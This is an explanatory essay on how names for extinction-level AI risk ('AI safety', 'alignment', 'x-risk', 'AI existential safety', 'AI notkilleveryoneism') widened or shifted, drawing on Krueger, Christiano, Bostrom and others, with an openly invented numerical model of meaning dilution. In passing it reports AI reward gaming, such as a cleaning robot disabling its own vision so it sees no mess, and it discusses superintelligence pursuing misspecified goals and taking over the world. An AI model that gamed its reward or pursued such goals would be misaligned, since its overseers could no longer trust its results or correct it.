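# New names for extinction-level AI risk: "x-risk", "AI existential safety", "catastrophic risk" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

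## What "AI safety" meant and why some people wanted another name

"AI safety" is the usual name for research and policy that aim to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, but people use it in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similarly severe disaster. Someone working on this might ask how to keep a machine much smarter than any human from killing everyone while it pursues a goal its makers never meant to give it. In the broad sense, AI safety means preventing any harm from AI, including extinction but also lesser harms such as a chatbot giving an offensive reply or a self-driving car hitting a cyclist.

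From about 2015, the broad sense of "AI safety" spread through universities, companies and governments. Some of the people who feared extinction felt they had lost the name, though they may never have been the only ones using it. They looked for terms that could refer only to extinction, and tried "existential risk" (or "x-risk"), "AI existential safety", "catastrophic risk" and "AI notkilleveryoneism".

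Semantic drift is gradual change in what people use a word to mean. Meanings can narrow, as when English "meat", which once covered food of any kind, came to mean only flesh. They can also widen, and dilution is the kind of widening in which a word for an extreme case comes to cover mild ones too. Psychologists have studied a similar process called "concept creep", in which words for harm widen over time. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes the term from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who described the process in 2016. For example, in the 1970s "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child against a less powerful one, but it later came to include single acts, unintended acts and acts against equals.

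### How the name spread

A small number of people worried that machines could end humanity well before most computer scientists took notice. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 and wrote there about "Friendly AI", meaning AI that on the whole benefits humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gathered the arguments into a widely read book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the charity evaluator GiveWell wrote that early in its own inquiry it had tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with these arguments.

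That changed quickly after January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, brought about 80 AI researchers and other experts to a conference in Puerto Rico. According to the institute's own newsletter, *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015), few AI researchers had been thinking about AI safety beforehand, and by the end nearly everyone present had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. Elon Musk gave $10 million for a program of "AI safety" grants, which drew nearly 300 applications, and 37 teams shared $7 million in the first round. The letter asked for systems that do what people want, an aim almost any engineer could endorse. In the announcement of his donation, preserved as Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk described the letter as leading researchers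 "saying that AI safety is important".

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) did more than any other paper to tie the name "AI safety" to ordinary engineering. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior arising from poor design, and mentioned in passing that public discussion often called reducing this risk "AI safety". Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. If rewarded for an environment free of messes, the robot might disable its own vision so that it finds none. They acknowledged scenarios of superintelligent agents with badly specified goals but set them aside because "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision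 to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that introduced the paper on Google's research blog.

The example of a cleaning robot worked because a superintelligence could have the same flaw. A machine that games its reward might only leave an office dirty if it is weak, but could do far more harm if it is strong, and Amodei and colleagues did expect their problems to matter more as AI advanced. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats their paper as the step that turned Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical worries into a technical agenda. But researchers could now work on the whole agenda without believing that AI might cause extinction, and many would have welcomed that. In the *Transcript* of a podcast about the paper, Conn (2016) described watching four White House symposia that summer at which researchers kept insisting that talks should cover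 only short-term issues.

The fullest statement that this widening was deliberate comes from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and long-time member of the community that fears extinction. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger (2026) writes that people adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to try to legitimize their concern by broadening it to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and gives *Concrete Problems* as the example. Krueger thinks this partly worked, but that it also diluted the term. When Krueger became a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, the other research director, Yarin Gal, went by "AI safety researcher" but not "AI existential safety researcher". Krueger says people had popularized the longer phrase to fight the same dilution that had seemed strategically useful a few years earlier.

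This is one participant's recollection about a decade later, and Krueger presents the claim about motive as a personal view. Amodei and colleagues gave another reason in print, that talk of extreme scenarios tends to be speculative and imprecise. The two explanations could both be true, since a person can sincerely hold that view and also see that it will be better received at a machine-learning conference. The effect is easier to establish than the intention. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had become the more popular term and the one more specific to extinction, though its meaning later broadened too, as Krueger's sequel, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, describes. Krueger says usage has since "come full circle", with "AI safety" again serving as shorthand for the narrow sense while also covering a larger set of concerns.

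### Was there an original meaning to lose?

People who complain that "AI safety" has been diluted assume that the term once had a narrower meaning. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini describe such a meaning in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), although they favor a broader one. They distinguish two main conceptions of the field. On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harms from future systems. They also discuss and reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They say the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety" itself.

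They support that point only with a footnote quoting MIRI on AI systems whose incentives "catastrophically conflict" with what people want. The quotation is undated and does not include the phrase "AI safety", so it is weak evidence. Better evidence comes from *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice about the 2015 letter from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It divides the signatories into "AI scientists" and "AI safety researchers". The people it names as AI safety researchers are Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, none of whom built cars or robots. In that circle in 2015, "AI safety researchers" plainly meant people who worried about superintelligence.

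Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give the opposite account in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They argue that discussion has recently narrowed to existential risk and overshadowed decades of engineering work on reliable systems. They searched two databases of academic literature, added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and reviewed the 383 that met their criteria. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a topic far removed from extinction. But their search accepted any AI paper with a word beginning in "safe", "robust" or "align", so a paper on robust classifiers could qualify even if its authors had never called their work AI safety. They also acknowledge leaving out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the online forums where much of the discussion about extinction took place. The review is good evidence that there is plenty of the broader kind of work, but much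 weaker evidence about who used the name first.

Fearnley and Habli use an older baseline, the discipline of safety science, which concerns unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property and the environment. By that standard, existential risk is itself a later addition to the meaning of "safety", as is systemic injustice. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the word originally referred to extinction. But the result depends on the baseline, which Fearnley and Habli chose partly because safety science offers a clear definition.

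The people who feared extinction can therefore fairly say they used "AI safety" early as the name of their own small field, but they can't claim the word "safety" or most of the engineering now called AI safety. Someone who first saw the phrase in 2016 without knowing this history, and took it to include car crashes, was reading ordinary English correctly.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the broad conception of AI safety is the better one, whatever the term's history. They think a concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central projects belong together and should help reduce harm from AI. On the first criterion, they point out that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, and a concept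 that includes only one of these problems in the field hides that connection. On the second, they argue that a research community built on the Catastrophic Conception, unlike one built on the broad conception, would automatically give lower priority to work on present harms and leave experts on those harms out of policy discussions. It would also favor insiders, because if two papers reported similar experiments, only the one framed in terms of future systems would count as AI safety.

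Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that a broad field would neglect catastrophe. They answer that a broad definition doesn't itself imply neglect. Work on catastrophe would have to compete with other work as a way of reducing harm, and it would win if it had more merit, though they suspect it doesn't. This answer is reasonable if the field ranks projects by merit, but the people who complain of dilution doubt that any field does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also observe that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. If so, researchers and funders have a reason to favor work on existing systems that is unrelated to how much harm it would prevent.

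They say explicitly that their argument applies not just to the phrase but to any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk from advanced AI, whatever it is called.

### What the complainants feared

By 2024 the complaint had reached the press. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Reed Albergotti (2024) reported that the new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and wanted different names for the work on each. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, thought people should be precise and say "deepfakes" if that was what worried them. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called the confusion purposeful and blamed people "obsessed with the DEI stuff".

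Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the reverse was true. Nelson said that foundational work on AI safety had always used a broad definition, and that the UK's institute had tried to narrow it.

Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on AI bias were broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to end that work. Krueger's history counts against this guess. If Krueger is right, the first people to broaden the term "AI safety" were the ones who feared extinction, and they did it to win allies.

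Part of the fear was that funding would be misallocated. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An intervention to shape policy dialogue*, one participant wanted to separate the safety of present-day AI from that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, because work on one might do little for the other. Another doubted that the label was attractive enough for misallocated funding to become a big problem. But the broad name had also helped bring in the 2015 grants, when money for the narrower worry had been hard to raise.

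Researchers could also drift away from the problem of extinction. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay by a critic of the movement, says that factions with smaller concerns co-opted "AI safety" to borrow its intellectual authority. In the forum discussion of the essay, a commenter who shares the fear of extinction complained that as the number of people working on "alignment" multiplied, many of them took up tractable problems and avoided the central one. The commenter called this "street-lighting", after the man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, and blamed much of it on the billions of dollars at AI companies and the incentives that money created, which a stricter name would not change.

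Public attention was another concern. Albergotti reported a worry that "AI safety" would become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI", and that disputes over the ethnicity of people in generated images could then damage work on bioweapon risks. Krueger thinks the Trump administration and technology interests did use this association to dismiss concerns about both unemployment and extinction, and that some organizations rebranded their work as "AI security".

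### The terms in order

Two of the four replacement terms are older than the quarrel, and people who feared extinction from AI put them to new use:

- "Existential risk", 2002. Bostrom gave the term its standard definition in a paper on threats to humanity of every kind, AI among them.
- "Catastrophic risk", 2008 at the latest. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited a book that year under the title *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The ordinary phrase is older.

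The other two came out of the reaction to dilution:

- "AI existential safety", 2020. Krueger and Andrew Critch put "existential safety" at the center of a long research agenda known as ARCHES, and by October of that year *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) was already comparing Critch's usage with Bostrom's.
- "AI notkilleveryoneism", by March 2023. Yudkowsky coined it, and a post on the website of MIRI (2023) used it on March 21 of that year, with "alignment" beside it in brackets.

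## How a name for an extreme danger comes to cover ordinary ones

A name for an extreme danger can widen in at least five ways. Outsiders adopt it for its prestige. Researchers who already use it move to milder problems that are easier to publish or fund, but keep the name. Companies apply it to their products. Speakers drop the qualifier that made a longer phrase precise. Opponents redefine it to discredit the people who use it. "AI safety" widened in some of these ways, and "AI alignment", the name that many people who feared extinction moved to next, widened in all five in little more than a decade.

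### How "AI alignment" widened

In the forum discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a researcher who goes by davidad traced the name "AI alignment" to "the value alignment problem", a phrase in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. By this account, Rob Bensinger of MIRI picked up the phrase from the essay, and Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Bensinger recalled in *When was the term AI alignment coined* that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. MIRI's drafts fit either account, since they used "Friendly AI" in late October 2014 and "aligned AI" by November 20. Someone who later asked Russell at an event reported that he denied coining the term, so it remains unclear who did.

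Russell's essay warned that a capable enough machine could do irreversible damage to humanity if its designers gave it an objective that covered only some of the things they care about. A machine optimizing such an objective will often push everything else to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalize this. But Russell added that engineers would also have to solve the problem for relatively unintelligent systems that work around people. Writing for Edge, an online magazine of essays by scientists, Russell gave the example of a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning and infers something about how desirable coffee is. So the phrase covered household robots almost from the start. One reader of the 2014 essay saw that companies could pay for the research without caring about the fate of humanity. For example, a firm whose trading software rewrites its own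 code would want proof that the new version still tries to make money.

MIRI dropped the qualifier almost at once. Bensinger recalled that its staff chose "(AI) alignment" over "value alignment". They had wanted a neutral word, since "Friendly AI" made the problem sound like a matter of giving a machine kind intentions. "Alignment" was neutral, but without "value" it no longer indicated what should match what, and office workers already used it for agreement of any kind. In a comment on *Alignment*, a 2025 Language Log post by the linguist Mark Liberman, someone in the tech industry recalled raising a concern with a manager, who answered, "I am totally aligned with you". People shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety" in the same way, and a listener may then think of self-driving cars.

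For a few years the vagueness of "alignment" did little harm, because nearly everyone who used the word knew what the others were afraid of. Paul Christiano, who later led the alignment team at OpenAI, was using it by 2016 and afterwards renamed a blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment". Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum opened that July. When Krueger wrote in 2021 that "alignment" was more specific to extinction than "safety", that fairly described the people who used it.

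Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* puts the turning point at GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could do most of what ChatGPT later did, but it only predicted the next word of a text and didn't follow instructions. A user who wanted a translation had to write a text that the translation would complete, such as a list of fruits with their French names that ended at "Apple", so that the most likely next word was "Pomme". Alignment techniques made these abilities available on request. In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions, and then ChatGPT.

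According to Krueger, problems that other researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to AI almost overnight. Those researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what people want. The older problem was getting a machine to *want* to do what people want, which is different, since a machine can fail at a task simply because it doesn't know how. This is one participant's account, but others in the field were worrying about the word at the same time.

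On October 7, 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT came out, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained a preference for "alignment" over "safety" in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (So8res, 2022). Soares conceded that "alignment" was also "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and might soon need a replacement. This circle's vocabulary was already far from everyday English. For example, Soares counted an AGI as "safe" if deploying it carried no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

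#### Researchers and companies

Researchers had good reasons to work on the milder problems. Christiano (2022), in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction at around 10 to 20%. Christiano wrote that existing systems couldn't take over the world but often did things their designers didn't want, so people could develop and test alignment techniques on them. Christiano was especially interested in training AI systems to be honest, which should get harder, and matter more, once people can no longer check what the systems tell them. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, agreed with Christiano's main worry but disputed that work on preventing extinction is separate from work on present systems.

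If Casper is right, a researcher can move from one to the other without noticing the change and keep using the same name. Another researcher can run the same experiment without thinking about extinction and be equally justified in calling it alignment research. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* splits the subject into "aimability", which means getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft", which means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. It estimates that almost all technical work called alignment is on aimability, but it gives no count, and the estimate can't show why researchers chose that work. Some chose it for funding and publications, as the "street-lighting" complaint holds, and others presumably thought it was the best available test of a method they would need later.

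For companies the motive is easier to see. In The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), Jessica Dai described how OpenAI and Anthropic made their chatbots "aligned". They start with a model that can answer questions but might also spew obscenities. The model produces two answers to a question, and a judge (a person for ChatGPT, another AI for Claude) picks the more helpful, harmless and honest one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict the judge's pick, and the developers use its predictions to improve the first model. Dai pointed out that this is almost exactly what a firm would do to build a better product, and that marketing departments had long collected human feedback from focus groups.

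Dai thought financial incentives often turned alignment research into "product development in disguise". The techniques changed how a chatbot sounded but not its underlying capabilities, which were what had worried people about extinction. When Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they produced "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy, studious and diligent. This suggested that training a model to avoid slurs had not removed the stereotype. Dai didn't want the companies to stop, and allowed that the methods might help with concrete harms, but objected that they were using one word for two different problems, preventing extinction and pleasing customers.

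In December 2022, Christiano worried that if companies held up very conservative and inoffensive chatbots as the great successes of alignment, people who found the chatbots annoying might turn against alignment as a whole, including the work meant to keep everyone alive. In the comments on his post, one reader thought the meaning of "alignment" had already "transmuted" into making AI express the correct politics. Another replied that this was wrong even about ChatGPT, where honesty and helpfulness each mattered more than politics.

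#### Opponents and outsiders

Opponents took up the new association within months. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (Guzman, 2023) reported on a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words that the investor published on his firm a16z's website on June 6, 2023. Andreessen wrote that people who thought AI would kill everyone had used the term "AI safety", and that people worried about societal "harms" used the newer term "AI alignment". He then asked whose values AI would have to align with, compared the field to content moderation on social media, and urged readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI.

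This reverses the history, because people who feared extinction had introduced the term "alignment" themselves. Andreessen may have believed his version, and by 2023 a reader who knew the word only from chatbots would have found it plausible. Whether or not he did, the redefinition helped his argument by letting him treat "alignment" as a demand for censorship. He also mentioned that the original safety camp now wanted to call its subject "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name he described as "not yet widely adopted" but "at least clear".

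By 2025 "alignment" was respectable enough for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a general scientific society, to give it a special track at its 2026 conference, though the organizers didn't give prestige as their reason. Liberman's post on Language Log reproduced the call for papers. One of its eight topics is superintelligence. The others include policies for spreading the benefits and risks of AI fairly, defending models against malicious users, and ways for affected people to help choose a system's values. The word had once named a worry that most AI researchers found silly, but it now attracted people who didn't share that worry. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger quotes a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

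### Whether "alignment" ever had one meaning

Complaints that the meaning of "alignment" has changed assume that it was once fixed, and the people best placed to know disagree about whether it was. In 2018 Christiano defined the word narrowly, saying that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An aligned AI can still make mistakes, such as buying apples because it wrongly believes that the person prefers them to oranges.

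Another participant in the forum discussions objected that "alignment" had originally meant something broader. The main evidence was a page that Yudkowsky wrote, apparently in 2015, which defined alignment as the whole subject of building very advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes in the real world. Further evidence came from Christiano's own call for funding proposals, *AI alignment topics*, which defined alignment broadly as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". However, the same document directs the money toward existential risk and explicitly away from short-term problems.

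Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's definition was far too broad to use. It would cover AI ethics research if that made outcomes better, and even work on making AI more capable if that helped. Nearly everyone in AI thinks their work does some good. Christiano argued that people who define a word so broadly can hardly complain when others use it for anything at all. He also pointed out that most of the problems people discussed under the name were about an AI's goals, and that MIRI's favorite analogy was pointing something in the right direction.

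Christiano partly conceded the point about dates, having first thought that Yudkowsky's page was written later than it was. Christiano accepted that some people had used "alignment" broadly from early on, but not that its meaning had *clearly* been broader, and switched to "intent alignment" for the narrow idea. A participant on MIRI's side attributed the confusion to a failure to coordinate with Russell, gave up on getting everyone to agree, and recommended saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference matters.

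All of these definitions leave out extinction. They were written with it in mind, for readers who were expected to think of it too, but a newcomer who looked the word up would have found nothing about everyone dying. A commenter in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* went back to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for support and found that it defines the related "control problem" in terms of harm to a project's interests, in a passage that is plainly about existential risk. The commenter ended up doubting that "AI alignment" had *ever* referred exclusively to that risk, which seems right. The word stayed narrow before 2020 mostly because of who used it, and an unwritten definition shared by a few hundred people was never going to survive the wider use that came with ChatGPT.

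### Treadmill, bleaching and creep

Soares's "semantic treadmill" is a variation on the psychologist Steven Pinker's "euphemism treadmill". Pinker (1994), in *The Euphemism Treadmill*, described how people invent a polite word for something distasteful, the word picks up the distaste, and they have to invent another. "Water closet" gave way to "toilet", then "bathroom", then "rest room". Pinker argued that a new name takes on the associations of the thing it names and doesn't improve how people see that thing. Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* credits Sharon Henderson Taylor with a forerunner, the "euphemism cycle", in 1974. The linguist John McWhorter, in a passage that Language Hat's *McWhorter on the Euphemism Treadmill* reproduces, calls the process inevitable and healthy. In his view, people can change their words faster than their thoughts, and the old thought then becomes attached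 to the new word.

Pinker's treadmill fits "alignment" badly. The treadmill changes only the feeling attached to a word, so "rest room" still refers to a toilet. "Alignment" came to refer to different things, and many people who used it for those things liked the word. The treadmill does fit the researcher who wanted no part of "that crazy safety stuff", and the organizations that turned to "AI security" once "AI safety" had political enemies. If people find the fear of extinction embarrassing, they will sooner or later find any clear name for it embarrassing too. But the treadmill gives no reason to expect that the name will also start to cover ordinary dangers such as car crashes.

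Linguists use "semantic bleaching" for a different process, in which a word loses elements of its meaning. The standard examples are words that become grammatical tools. *Introduction* (2016), the opening article of a journal issue on language and cognition, gives the French *pas*, a noun meaning "step" that loses that meaning entirely when it is used for "not". English *very* comes from the Latin for "true", and according to *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026) it now only marks degree. The same paper found that *utterly*, which once meant "to the outer extreme", bleached only partly and came to specialize in strengthening words for absence, failure and negation. An extreme word can therefore keep some of its force for a long time if speakers reserve it for particular kinds of words.

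The comparison with bleaching is loose here too, since "alignment" has not become a grammatical tool and a conference track with eight topics still has plenty of content. But *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports that bleaching starts where an adverb comes before an adjective that already means something similar, as in "insanely jealous". Because "jealous" already suggests some insanity, the adverb can lose its own sense without being missed. Something like this may explain why qualifiers disappear. At MIRI in 2014 "value" added nothing to "alignment", and among people who talk about extinction every day "existential" adds nothing to "safety". The short form then spreads to people who would have needed the missing word to understand what was meant.

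"Concept creep" is the closest match of the three. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) wrote that concepts creep horizontally when they come to cover new kinds of thing and vertically when they come to cover milder ones. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes how "bullying" did both, spreading from the playground to offices and the internet and coming to include milder acts. "AI safety" crept horizontally when it came to include privacy, and vertically when it came to include a rude reply. "Alignment" did much the same when it came to include public participation and then chatbots that ignore instructions.

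Unlike Haslam's concepts, which started with fairly definite meanings, "alignment" started with several. Meanings can also shrink. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* notes that a concept that came to exclude its milder cases would be contracting, in Haslam's terms. "AI safety" partly did this when people went back to using it as shorthand for preventing extinction.

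In *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, the philosopher Eve Kitsik (2025) defines the "inflation" of a problem as a change in practice in which people use a term to point to a problem in more kinds of cases, and accept it when others do. Kitsik thinks critics who say this makes communication harder underrate speakers, who can always add a word. Someone who fears that "racism" has become too broad can still say which kind, or how much, and people who wanted to complain about strangers on the street could describe the behavior long before "sexual harassment" covered it. Kitsik suggests instead that the two sides are fighting over collective attention. A community uses such terms to decide which problems get money, time and space, so it matters which cases the terms cover.

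This describes the quarrel over "AI safety" well. Yudkowsky and the researchers on bias mostly understood what the other side meant, but they worried about whose problem a government institute or a funder would work on. Kitsik also warns against assuming that only the political left inflates concepts, since conservatives have also widened "censorship" and "cancelling". Andreessen's treatment of alignment as a speech code could be another example.

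Kitsik's argument works less well for "aligned". Widening "bullying" makes more behavior count as a problem, whereas widening "alignment" to include following instructions makes more machines count as having solved one. Kitsik quotes the sociologists Campbell and Manning on "safety", where the inflation makes fewer situations count as safe, but widening "aligned" lowers the standard. Krueger complains that when companies call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them, and that the word conflates a tool that behaves as intended with an agent one could trust with real power. All the confusions on Krueger's list make the situation look better than it is. A speaker could clear them up with a qualifier, as Kitsik says, but a company selling a model has little reason to add one.

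### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model helps to show how easily newcomers can swamp a meaning. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a name has *c* core users, all of whom mean extinction by it, and *n* newcomers, of whom a fraction *q* mean extinction too. The narrow share, or the proportion of all users who mean extinction, is then

(*c* + *qn*) / (*c* + *n*)

With 1,000 core users, 9,000 newcomers and *q* = 0.1, the share is (1,000 + 900) / 10,000, or 19%, even though no core user has changed their mind. The share falls toward *q* as more newcomers arrive. With 99,000 of them, it would be about 11%, and the core users would barely affect it.

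An off-putting name changes who starts using it. Suppose a name like "AI notkilleveryoneism" repels half of the newcomers who mean extinction and 98% of the rest. Of the 900 who mean extinction, 450 stay, and of the other 8,100, only 162 do. The share of users who mean extinction rises to about 90%, but the total number of users falls from 10,000 to about 1,600. Alternatively, people could keep the ordinary name and persuade more newcomers to mean extinction by it. If *q*, the fraction of newcomers who do, rises to 0.5, the share is 55%.

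| Case | All users | Users who mean extinction | Narrow share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary name, *q* = 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,900 | 19% |
| Off-putting name, repels 98% of the rest | 1,612 | 1,450 | 90% |
| Off-putting name, repels 80% of the rest | 3,070 | 1,450 | 47% |
| Ordinary name, *q* = 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,500 | 55% |

The off-putting name gives the highest share of users who mean extinction but the smallest number of them, smaller even than the ordinary name had at 19%. That trade may suit a small forum whose members just want to talk without explaining themselves, but a campaign needs more people. The third row is a reason for caution about the second, because even a name that puts off 80% of the wrong newcomers leaves the extinction meaning in a minority when they outnumber the right ones nine to one to begin with. To get a 90% share with the ordinary name, *q* would have to be about 0.89,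 which is a lot to expect from persuasion.

The model gives every user equal weight, although a company's product launch reaches far more people than a forum post. It gives each user one fixed meaning, although many people use "AI safety" both ways in the same week. It assumes that core users stay, although Soares was ready to abandon "alignment" in 2022. It omits opponents who change what listeners understand by the name without ever adopting it. It also treats *q* as independent of how newcomers learn the name, although someone who learns it on a product team is surely less likely to mean extinction by it than someone who learns it from Bostrom. Finally, it ignores the people whom an off-putting name repels. Most of them go on using "AI safety" or "alignment" for whatever they were doing, and some would have come to worry about extinction if they had stayed.

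## "Existential risk" and "x-risk"

"Existential risk", the oldest of the four terms, was Bostrom's name for any danger that could ruin humanity's whole future, whether an asteroid or a machine. The word "existential" in "AI existential safety" comes from it. People who feared extinction from AI could use a term with a careful published definition, which "alignment" lacked. But that definition covers more than extinction, and many people who use the term don't follow it.

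### Bostrom's definition

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one in which a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have become.

One of Bostrom's examples meets only the second half of his definition. A religious or ecological movement takes over the world, uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and stops technological progress forever. This would be an existential disaster even if nobody died and people were comfortable, as most are in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which Bostrom cites as a scenario of this type.

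To separate existential risks from lesser ones, Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each of them would suffer). People can recover from an endurable harm or learn to live with it. A terminal harm kills them or irreversibly cripples their prospects, so a life sentence in prison is terminal for the prisoner. Probability also affects how serious a risk is, but not its category.

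| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Whether a harm is existential depends largely on whether it is permanent. Bostrom counted a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable, though "extremely horrible", because humanity could recover. A world tyranny that could never fall might be existential even if it were less cruel. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be existential, although it could be terminal for the cities it hit.

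The table does not distinguish harms to everyone now alive from harms that also reach future generations. Aging, for example, is global and terminal because it will kill everyone now alive unless someone cures it, but a later generation could still find the cure. In a talk at a 2006 conference on superintelligence, Bostrom therefore added a larger scope for harms that reach future generations. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published the text as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) extends the scale to "pan-generational" scope, which covers all or almost all future generations, and replaces "terminal" with "crushing". It defines an existential risk as one that is at least pan-generational and crushing.

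The 2013 paper also divides existential risks into four classes:

- Human extinction, before humanity reaches "technological maturity", or close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could ever achieve.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets that far, for example because civilization collapses and nobody rebuilds it.
- Flawed realization, in which humanity gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
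- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity gets there with good prospects and later loses them.

Bostrom complained that most discussion had dealt only with extinction, and argued that the other classes could be about as bad. His argument starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all later history.

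Bostrom roughly estimated how many lives that history could hold. If Earth can support a billion people at a time and stays habitable for a billion years, there is room for about 10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶ hundred-year lives. If extinction is so bad because all those people lose a good future, then a miserable future that nobody can escape loses much of the same value, which is why the second half of the definition covers such futures.

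### From asteroids to AI

The earliest use of "x-risk" that can readily be found is in the headline on IEET's transcript of Bostrom's talk, dated September 8, 2007. The *x-risk* entry in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, gives the same earliest use. Bostrom said "existential risk" in full in the talk. Yudkowsky also wrote it out in *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a mailing-list message that announced a draft chapter on AI and existential risk. Nobody seems to have established who shortened the term. The headline doesn't explain the abbreviation, so readers may already have known it, and older examples could well survive in archives.

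That headline paired x-risk with AI, but AI was then one danger among many. In 2002 Bostrom had listed ways for intelligent life to die out, roughly from most to least probable. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Natural disease and asteroids came near the bottom. The 2006 talk suggested research on Friendly AI alongside disease surveillance and asteroid tracking.

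AI became the main focus partly because people who compared the dangers came to think it was the largest. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the write-up of a podcast interview, reproduces estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord published in *The Precipice* (2020). For the next hundred years, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet. AI made up more than half of his total of 1 in 6. These estimates are subjective, but someone who accepts them will naturally talk mostly about AI.

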